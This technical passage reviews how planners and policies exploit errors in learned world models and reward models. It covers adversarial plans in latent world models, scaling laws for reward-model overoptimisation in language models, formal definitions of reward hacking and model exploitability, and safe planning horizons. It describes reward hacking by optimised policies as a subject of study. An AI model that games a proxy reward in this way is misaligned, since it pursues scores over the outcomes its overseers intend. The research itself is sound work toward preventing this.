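| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
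| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The adversarial rate is somewhat harsh because it compares the final plan with the best of up to thirty attempts. A planner whose plans stayed close to the threshold for success would get a rate above zero even without drifting towards the model's errors. On Wall, however, there is direct evidence of drift. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

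The high adversarial rates for DINO-WM on Wall come mostly from a fault in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the adversarial plans exploited this error with oversized actions. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the cross-entropy planner's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and its success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The 52% therefore mostly measures how well a planner finds a fault in a dataset, and is a poor estimate of the effect of scarce data alone. Tian and colleagues traced the cause only for Wall, so the 47% on Reacher, a task of moving a jointed arm, remains unexplained.

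The model's validation loss was normal, so the usual test did not reveal the fault. On TwoRoom, a technical correction to LeWM cut validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, while the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. That rise represents only a few problems and may be due to chance, but the fivefold reduction in prediction error did not make the planner safer.

### Why clipping and novelty scores failed

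The adversarial plans on Wall used oversized actions, so one remedy is to clip every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success to 0.52. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of the planned actions had been outside the range. The plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, which limits on individual actions cannot exclude.

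On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the rate of adversarial plans from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70. These figures imply that the search found a solution at some point for only about 71% of the problems, down from 83%. Some actions outside the recorded range had evidently been useful, and clipping removed them along with the harmful ones.

Another idea is to let the planner run and then reject suspicious plans. Novelty scores flag these by measuring how much a predicted trajectory differs from the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on the problems the search had solved at some point, measuring how often each ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did it 47% of the time on Wall and 46% on Cube, and the best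 of the other novelty scores reached 56% and 63%. The predicted cost reached 51% and 55%.

These scores fail because they are computed from the predicted trajectory, which the planner has optimised to end at something resembling the goal. A failing plan therefore has a realistic predicted future. On Wall, the predicted end of every adversarial plan but one was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, at up to 63%, and reached at most 56% on Cube. Tian and colleagues had more success penalising plans whose actions do not match their predicted states, which raised final success on Wall to 0.76.

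### The curves for reward models

The rise and fall on Wall resembles a pattern that researchers had already measured in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

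They express the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed

R = d × (α − β·d)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d × (α − β·log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the decline begins. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

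The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which for best-of-n sampling is at d = α/(2β). The whole gain is gone at twice that distance, but getting there takes many more samples because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, the formula implies that it returns to its starting value at about five million samples per question. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the peak distance. In the reported runs without an explicit penalty on divergence, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. It is therefore much easier to overshoot with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling.

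Larger proxies did better. Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count under best-of-n sampling, while under reinforcement learning α stayed the same and β shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues interpret β mainly as a measure of extremal failure, which would mean that a larger reward model is more reliable outside its training distribution.

More data also helped proxies of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they were all barely better than chance. Larger proxies generally improved faster as data was added. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, whereas four times as much new data helped substantially. The constants did not vary with the amount of data according to a clean law.

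A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The study's averages do not show how individual answers were scored. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers from the language model, a small proxy scored a sponge highest. Among 100, its top answer was a passage about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. Among 30,000, its top answer was a remark about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is therefore fallible too, and the curves measure the gap between two reward models. They do not include any further gap between the gold model and human judgement.

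### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first prove that, in a simplified setting with normally distributed true scores, no method can gain more than

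σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true scores, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term is a version of the bound for the best of n draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant, so the gain cannot exceed the expected maximum over that many draws.

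The formula implies that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data. The optimiser misses some of the available improvement if it is allowed less divergence than this, and risks fitting the proxy's errors if it is allowed more. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, roughly doubles the divergence worth using but raises the upper bound on the gain by only about 40%.

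In the experiments, the peak gold score did rise with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for growth proportional to √M and 57% for growth proportional to M. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart for that proxy. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M. On either curve, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold scores, which someone optimising against real human preferences would not have.

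The curve has also appeared, in the same general shape, with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human comparisons in a single stage, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so there is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the curve is logarithmic.

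A rise followed by a fall is only one of four possible patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025 for methods such as best-of-n, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The others are steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by improvement. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

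Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback should help. Under the original formula, if the constants stay the same from round to round, splitting the optimisation into k rounds would add β·d·log k to the final score, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining slowed overoptimisation but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

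### Where the loss is small

Of the thirteen combinations that Tian and colleagues tested, six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, and two of those six lost none. With the same planner, DINO-WM lost 52% on Wall and 0% on PointMaze, so the type of model alone does not determine the rate.

Replanning reduces the damage further. The released evaluation of DINO-WM on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before plans begin to deteriorate, then lets the agent plan again from where it ended up. With this setup, the same model and planner reached a success rate of 0.88 by the second plan. This result alone gives no reason to suspect that a longer search does harm.

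Predicted and actual returns can also agree closely. The planner in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes five candidate plans from a trained policy and improves each with a single gradient step through the world model. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, and they suggest this is because the planner uses a short horizon and replans at every step.

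This is good evidence that light optimisation over a short horizon can be safe, but it doesn't show much more than that. The planner used 75 model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same experiments, so it put little optimisation pressure on the model. It also averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the model is in the states a good controller would reach. Elsewhere in the paper, more optimisation steps or a longer horizon made performance worse in some environments. The learned value estimates also had sizeable errors on a harder task, a simulated running dog.

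A planner can have a high success rate and a low adversarial rate even when its score fails to pick out the best plan. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the action sequences that planners considered when using DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. The scores were better than chance overall, but choosing by score often meant passing over a successful sequence that the search had already found. On PointMaze, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, although the top-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. Zhang and Li attribute much of the success to a wide search and replanning.

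### When the scoring is at fault

Some failures that look like exploitation come from a mismatch in timing, not from prediction errors. Vesessook and Yang described this mismatch in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). If a planner scores only the predicted state at its horizon but replans after the first few steps, the controller abandons each plan before reaching the state that was scored.

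Suppose the robot arm plans twenty movements and carries out five before replanning. A plan that wastes the first five and catches up in the other fifteen has the same score as one that starts pushing at once, so the arm could waste five movements, replan, and waste five more, even if every prediction were correct.

When Vesessook and Yang scored the state at the end of the executed steps instead, a LeWM-style model's performance on PushT and TwoRoom recovered. Summing costs along the whole trajectory largely restored performance on a wider set of standard tasks. Changing when states were scored was not enough on a harder version of TwoRoom, in which heading straight for the goal is misleading. The best scoring method of this kind reached 26.5%, while a system that steered through intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest match from the data also performed well,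 so the result is stronger evidence against the original scoring than for any particular replacement.

The distance to the goal can itself be a poor measure of progress. If the goal is just behind a wall, the closest position on the agent's side may be up against the wall, far from the door. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) uses the term "terminal metric failure" for cases where the model's features contain the information the task requires, but the cost ranks plans badly and changing only the cost improves control. In its example, the agent stayed near the wall when the cost was the ordinary distance between features, but went through the door when the cost was trained to reflect which states are reachable.

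Replacing the learned model with the real simulator separates the two explanations, because any remaining failure cannot come from prediction error. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) did this on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks and found that planning still failed when the target lay beyond the end of the imagined rollout, a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved.

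Poor scoring does not, however, explain the decline Tian and colleagues found on Wall. They executed each plan in full, so the mismatch in timing could not arise. They also applied the planner's own cost to the image the simulator reached, and this true cost rose after iteration 11 while the predicted cost kept falling. If the choice of cost had been the only problem, both would have fallen. Scoring may still have contributed to the 26 Wall problems that no iteration solved.

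## How far ahead an imperfect model can be trusted

Several planners in the previous section did little damage because they looked a short way ahead and replanned often. Short predictions are more accurate, but a planner that relies on them can miss plans whose rewards come later. Theory describes how quickly errors build up and why a long horizon can lead to bad choices, but it is less useful for choosing the number of steps.

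### How one-step errors compound

Suppose the robot arm's model misplaces the block by 1 millimetre at every step. After the first step, the model starts from its own previous prediction, so each new error adds to what remains of the old ones. If the dynamics leave old errors unchanged, a twenty-step prediction can be off by 20 millimetres. If each step enlarges existing errors by 20%, as might happen when the block starts to rotate off the gripper, the prediction can be off by 187 millimetres. If each step shrinks them by 20%, as a guide rail might, the error never exceeds 5 millimetres. These figures assume that the one-step error stays at 1 millimetre, which may not hold once the predictions drift from the recorded data.

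The *simulation lemma* bounds the damage for any dynamics. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it while studying how long a learner must explore before it can act well. Take a task whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are known exactly. For each state and action, the total variation distance between the model and reality is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Let δ be the largest such share over all states and actions, and let h = 1/(1 − g) be the effective horizon, which is also the highest possible return. The original lemma states that for every policy

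|true return − predicted return| ≤ g·δ·h².

At each step, the model puts a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states, and each such error can change the future return by at most h. This can happen at all h steps, so the total error in the predicted return is at most δh².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors repeatedly, because probability that has already gone astray cannot go astray again. Their proof instead tracks the overlap, meaning the share of probability that the model and reality still have in common:

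1. Both start in the same state, so the overlap is 1.
2. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ.
3. The overlapping part earns the same reward in both. The rest can differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ.
4. Discounting and adding up these differences gives

|true return − predicted return| ≤ 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − δ)) = h × (h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

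With g = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. For δ = 0.05, the original lemma's bound on the error is 495, which is meaningless because it exceeds that maximum, while the new bound is 83. For δ = 0.01, the bounds are 99 and 50. For δ = 0.0001, both are about 1. When δ is this small, the two bounds nearly match and both grow with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound exactly, so no better bound is possible from δ and h alone. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 for each step it holds the block on the mark, and there is a 1% chance per step that the block slips off the table for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that leaves out the slip predicts a return of 100, when the true return is about 50. The slip has the same effect on the return as lowering the discount factor to about 0.98.

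The policy a planner chooses can fall short of the best policy by up to twice this bound, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one.

The lemma is hard to apply to a learned model because of how δ is defined. δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those for which there are no data, so test error is a poor guide to it. It is also measured in total variation, which does not depend on how far a wrong prediction is from the true state. If the real dynamics are deterministic and the model misplaces the block by a millimetre, it puts all its probability on the wrong state and δ is 1. The lemma is therefore more useful for showing how errors grow with the horizon than for estimating their size in a particular robot.

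### Why a shorter horizon can give a better policy

The simulation lemma holds for every policy, but a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a shorter horizon reduces this problem by limiting the policies the planner can choose from.

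Planning with an imperfect model can involve two discount factors: the true one, which is part of the task and determines how good a policy really is, and the planning one, which the designer may set lower. For fixed rewards, the planning discount factor determines how many policies are optimal under at least one possible set of dynamics. At zero, only the immediate reward counts, so barring ties there is just one such policy, which takes the most rewarding action in every state. As the planning discount factor rises, the set gains policies and loses none. This is because a policy that is optimal at a low discount factor in one world is also optimal at a higher one in a copy of that world where every action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. With S states and A actions, the set eventually includes at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, provided that some states offer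 a higher best reward than others.

With a long horizon and few data, the planner is choosing from a very large set on noisy evidence. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in ordinary statistics, where a model with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in its data. They assume that the designer has n recorded outcomes of every action in every state. Writing H for the true effective horizon, h for the planning one and N(h) for the number of policies in the set, they prove that with probability at least 1 − p the planner's loss is at most

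(H − h) + 2h² × √( ln(2·S·A·N(h)/p) / (2n) )

if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The term H − h is the cost of neglecting distant rewards. The other term is the cost of model error, which grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. The best horizon therefore tends to lengthen as data accumulate.

The formula gives a very weak numerical guarantee. For 10 states, 2 actions, a true horizon of 100, 50 outcomes per action and 95% confidence, the bound is smallest at a planning horizon of one step, where it limits the loss to 99.5 out of a possible 100. The evidence that an intermediate horizon works best comes from experiments.

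Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to 5 of the 10 states with random probabilities, and the true discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they drew many datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with 10 random actions, and fitted a model to each dataset. They then planned exactly in that model with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss in the real problem. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as the planning discount factor increased. The best discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. This range corresponds to an effective horizon of less than 3 steps, compared with the task's true horizon of 100.

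These horizons are probably so short partly because the problems are random. When every action scatters the system over half the states, its effects fade within a few steps, and planning further ahead gains little. An arm that must first move around the block needs a longer horizon. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine which features of the rewards and dynamics keep the loss from a short horizon small when the model is accurate.

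The pattern also appeared in a planner with perfect rules, whose errors in predicting the future came only from limited sampling. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, which samples possible futures from the current state, on a benchmark called RockSample. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled trajectories, an intermediate search depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

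A designer who has only a fixed dataset still has to choose how far ahead to plan. Jiang and colleagues tried using cross-validation to make this choice. They fitted one model to part of the data, planned in it with several discount factors, and scored the resulting policies in a second model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size they tested. The method is promising because it needs no further interaction with the real system, but their data came from random actions in a tiny problem and covered most of what a policy could do. If the data for a block-pushing task include no pushes on the block's corner, neither model has data on what such a push would do, so the second cannot be relied on to reveal the first one's mistake.

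### Two models that rank policies differently

A planner doesn't need accurate returns as long as the ranking is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by rankings. Two dynamics models are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two models. If one of the models is the real dynamics, a planner using the other would prefer the worse policy of the pair.

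The main theorem states that such a pair always exists under three conditions:

- There are finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two.
- The set of policies contains an open subset. This means that it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies sufficiently close to it.
- Neither model gives every policy the same return, and the two models do not rank all policies identically.

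Restricting the planner to good policies does not help, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best. It also applies to the set of almost deterministic policies.

Suppose a model predicts that one percentage point more of fast pushes raises a policy's return by 2, and one point more of corner pushes raises it by 1. In reality, the first change raises the return by 1 and the second by 2. The model is right that both changes are improvements. But if the arm makes one point more of fast pushes and one point fewer of corner pushes, the predicted return rises by 1 and the true return falls by 1. In general, the gradient of the return is the direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the gradients of the predicted and true returns point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers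 the other.

The remaining case is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Because the expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, gradients that line up throughout a small region line up everywhere. The two models then rank all policies identically, which the third condition rules out.

The theorem proves less than the title *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests. The two policies may be almost the same, the difference in return may be tiny, and a learning algorithm may never encounter either policy. The paper acknowledges that small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem also does not cover a planner that compares a finite list of candidates, such as the arm's 2,500 imagined pushes. The paper looks for conditions under which a finite set of policies allows two models to differ in their rankings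 without reversing any pair, and finds no general guarantee. But its counterexample is harmless, because every possible model ranks the task's three policies in the correct order.

### The parallel result for rewards

This definition adapts an earlier one for reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible among policies that clean each room either always or never. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true rewards are 1 and 2.

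The safe proxy stops being safe once policies can be random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The proxy values them at 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable rewards exist, given a minor extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies.

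The proof by Skalse and colleagues does not carry over directly to dynamics models. A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so it is linear in the reward function. A change in the dynamics alters how often the policy visits every state, so the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The gradient argument avoids this difficulty and yields their theorem as a special case.

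Both results are limited by a strict definition of unhackability. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is still approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful definition should specify how low the true reward must fall for behaviour to count as hacking.

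### A safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* responds to this problem with a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Adding the two preferences together gives more than 2ε, and this sum cannot exceed the model's error on one policy plus its error on the other. If the bound of Lobel and Parr is at most ε, such a disagreement is therefore impossible. Solving for the horizon at which the bound equals ε gives the *safe horizon*:

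H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, or about a second for the robot arm. Planning over 101 steps, or about ten seconds, requires an error of at most 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller for a horizon roughly ten times as long.

This relationship between accuracy and safe horizon depends on keeping the tolerance fixed while the highest possible return grows. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of a highest return of 11, but only about 1% of a highest return of 101. If the designer sets the tolerance at one tenth of the highest possible return, the safe horizon is roughly proportional to accuracy.

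| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance one tenth of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With a safe horizon of 11, rewards after the eleventh step still count, because a discount factor only reduces their weight. By a formula of Kearns and Singh, a planner with this effective horizon has to predict 27 steps to capture all but 1 unit of the return.

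The guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. It excludes cases in which the two models give different policies the higher score, each by a margin of more than ε. But the learned model might score a bad policy only slightly above a better one. The true loss can then exceed ε, although the same addition shows that it cannot exceed 2ε.

The formula can also be far too cautious. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples with three states and a highest possible return of 10. In the first, δ was 0.81 and the largest disagreement was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. In the second, δ was 0.64 and the largest disagreement was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The model with the larger one-step error was less exploitable, so δ alone is a poor way to compare models.

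### Short rollouts from real states

A controller can pursue distant goals even when its model is run only a few steps ahead. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) achieved this by separating the horizon of the model from the horizon of the task. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), stores the states that the real system visits. It picks a stored state at random, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and trains the policy on the resulting data. These k-step runs are called *branched rollouts*. A learned value function estimates the return beyond the last step. Because the starting states come from the whole length of real trajectories, the policy also gets practice in late stages of the task.

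Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case bound for this scheme. Let m be the model's average error on data from the old policy, and d the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' choice of action. With rewards of at most 1, the true return is at least the return estimated from branched rollouts minus a penalty, which simplifies to

2h × [ (gᵏ·h + 2)·d + k·(m + 2d) ].

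The part containing gᵏ reflects the old policy's influence on where rollouts begin, and shrinks as they get longer. The part containing k reflects the accumulated errors. Each extra step subtracts gᵏ·d, which is at most d, from the expression in square brackets and adds m + 2d, which is at least 2d. The penalty is therefore always smallest at k = 0, so the bound, taken literally, implies that the model should not be used at all.

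The problem comes from the term 2d. This term follows from assuming that the model's accuracy deteriorates as fast as possible when the policy changes, so that nothing learned under the old policy carries over to the new one. To measure the actual rate, Janner and colleagues trained models on data from one policy, continued to improve the policy, and measured the models' error on each later version without retraining them. The error increased as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data. Those models were more accurate on familiar behaviour and also generalised better to nearby behaviour.

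If m′ is the model's error under the new policy, the penalty becomes

2h × [ gᵏ·h·d + k·m′ ].

One more step now reduces the bracket by gᵏ·d and adds m′. The first step is worth taking if the model's error, m′, is smaller than the change in the policy, d. The measured generalisation therefore justifies using the model. This support is only qualitative, because the experiment measured prediction loss against the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policies, while the formula needs total variation distances for both the model's error and the change in the policy.

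This bound justifies rollouts of more than zero steps, but they need not be short. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as justifying short rollouts, but with g = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if m′ is 90% of d, 69 steps if m′ is half of d, and about 230 if m′ is a tenth of d. The penalty is also too large to guarantee anything useful. With d = 0.05 and m′ = 0.025, the penalty is about 845 at the best length, in a task whose highest possible return is 100.

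The case for keeping rollouts short rests on experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased their length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps still worked but did worse than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the model-free method it builds on did after 3 million. Training that model-free method equally hard on the real data alone gave only a small improvement, so the model accounted for most of the gain.

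Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They attribute this to the short rollouts. It probably also helped that MBPO used an ensemble of seven networks and kept collecting real data. Offline learning can't collect new data, so the result is weaker evidence for that setting.

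Very short rollouts have drawbacks too. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that branching greatly reduces error in the estimated return, but that a policy trained only on the rewards within very short branches becomes shortsighted. MBPO relies on its value function to prevent this, but short rollouts can also interfere with learning that function, as a later section explains.

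A single value of k also doesn't account for differences between states. The arm's model may be reliable for thirty steps while the gripper moves through empty space, but for only two once it touches the block. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

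## What a more expressive model gains and what it risks

As well as restricting the planner by shortening its horizon, a designer can change the model itself. The main choice is how expressive to make it, meaning how wide a range of functions it can represent. A planner can exploit the errors that come from too little expressiveness or too much. A model limited to simple functions gets complicated dynamics wrong however much data it has, while one that can represent almost anything fits the data closely, but the data do little to constrain its predictions elsewhere.

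### Simple models misfit, flexible models extrapolate freely

Suppose the robot arm's gripper starts one centimetre from the block and moves forward by a centimetres, where a is at most two. The block stays still until the gripper reaches it and then moves with it, so its true displacement is zero up to a = 1 and a − 1 beyond that. With unlimited data spread evenly over this range, the best-fitting straight line is a/2 − 1/4. If the task is to move the block by two millimetres, the line predicts that a gripper movement of nine millimetres will do exactly that. This plan gets a perfect score in the model, but the real gripper stops one millimetre short of the block and doesn't move it.

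This error lies inside the recorded range, so keeping the planner near the data would not prevent it. However, the line is never wrong by more than 2.5 millimetres within that range, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the misfit.

A Gaussian process is more flexible but usually assumes smoothness. The common "squared exponential" version takes the outputs at two inputs to have a correlation of

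exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length-scale, is fitted to the data. Contact is hard for such a model, because the block's behaviour changes abruptly when the gripper touches it. A long length-scale blurs the change, and a short one keeps it sharp but lets each data point inform only its close neighbours. Three length-scales from a data point, the correlation is down to about 1%. Far from all the data, the prediction returns to a default that the designer chose in advance.

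A model that defaults to predicting no change in unfamiliar situations can be cautious for one task and optimistic for another. It would predict that an unfamiliar push leaves the block where it is, and a planner trying to move the block gains nothing from that error. But a planner trying to keep a pole upright could gain a great deal, because in an unfamiliar region the model would predict that the pole stays up without any balancing.

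A neural network has no such default. Most networks in this field are built from units that are linear on either side of a threshold, so their predictions continue along straight lines far from the data. The slopes depend partly on the random starting weights. In the earlier example of push speeds, the true score at four times the fastest recorded speed was −2.4, and a straight line fitted to the records predicted 3.66. A network that matched the true curve perfectly over the records and then kept its final slope would predict 3.0, which is almost as wrong even though the network fits the data far better than the line does.

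### PILCO and PETS

Two methods from the 2010s kept models of these kinds and added a measure of their uncertainty. PILCO, the 2011 method of Deisenroth and Rasmussen, used Gaussian processes to predict the change in the state at each step. It represented the predicted state as a bell curve, passed the whole curve through the model to get the next one, and chose the policy with the lowest expected cost. The cost ran from 0 at the target to 1 far away:

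cost = 1 − exp(−distance² / width²).

In PILCO, uncertainty affected the policy only through this average. With a width of 1, a state predicted to be exactly on target has a cost of 0, but the expected cost rises to 0.42 if the prediction has a standard deviation of 1. A state predicted to be three units from the target has a cost of almost 1 if the prediction is certain, but an expected cost of 0.88 if the standard deviation is 2. Averaging therefore discourages uncertain plans near the goal and favours them when the known alternatives are poor. This is useful when the controller can try a plan and learn from the result, but riskier when it cannot.

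PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience, at most a tenth of what earlier methods had needed. From about 30 seconds of experience on a simulated unicycle, it learned a controller that kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of test runs.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen also tested what the uncertainty contributed. When they kept the Gaussian process's average prediction but discarded its variance, the system failed to learn the pole task in simulation. The first records contained no states near the upright position, so predictions there fell back to PILCO's default, that the state would not change, and the policy search treated them as certain.

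PILCO was limited by its smoothness assumption and by computation that grows steeply with the amount of data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, which can represent contacts and handle large datasets. Neural networks had a poor reputation for this work because they overfit small datasets. Earlier studies had often found that simple linear models, refitted for each moment of a movement, controlled robots better.

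PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the method of Chua and colleagues, uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a bell curve instead of a single next state. The bell curves represent randomness in the world, and the ensemble represents uncertainty due to limited data. To score a plan, PETS simulates 20 trajectories with the ensemble and averages their rewards. It searches for the best plan with the cross-entropy method and replans at every step.

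The ensemble is necessary because a single network's bell curve is unreliable away from the data. Chua and colleagues note that its variance takes arbitrary values there and can disrupt planning. A network can be wrong about the effect of an unfamiliar push and still predict a low variance. Averaging over five networks reduces the error if they make different mistakes. If one network overrates a plan by 10 points and the other four are correct, the average is only 2 points too high.

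In one variant of PETS, each imagined trajectory uses the same network at every step. This matters for long plans because a wrong model tends to be wrong in the same way at each step. Suppose the networks have constant biases of about 1 millimetre per step, in different directions. After twenty steps, trajectories that each use one network have spread by about 20 millimetres. If they switch networks at random, many of the errors cancel and the spread is only about 4.5 millimetres. PILCO treated model uncertainty as fresh noise at each step, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge can understate that uncertainty. In the PETS experiments, however, the method of propagating uncertainty made only a minor difference, and the choice of model mattered more.

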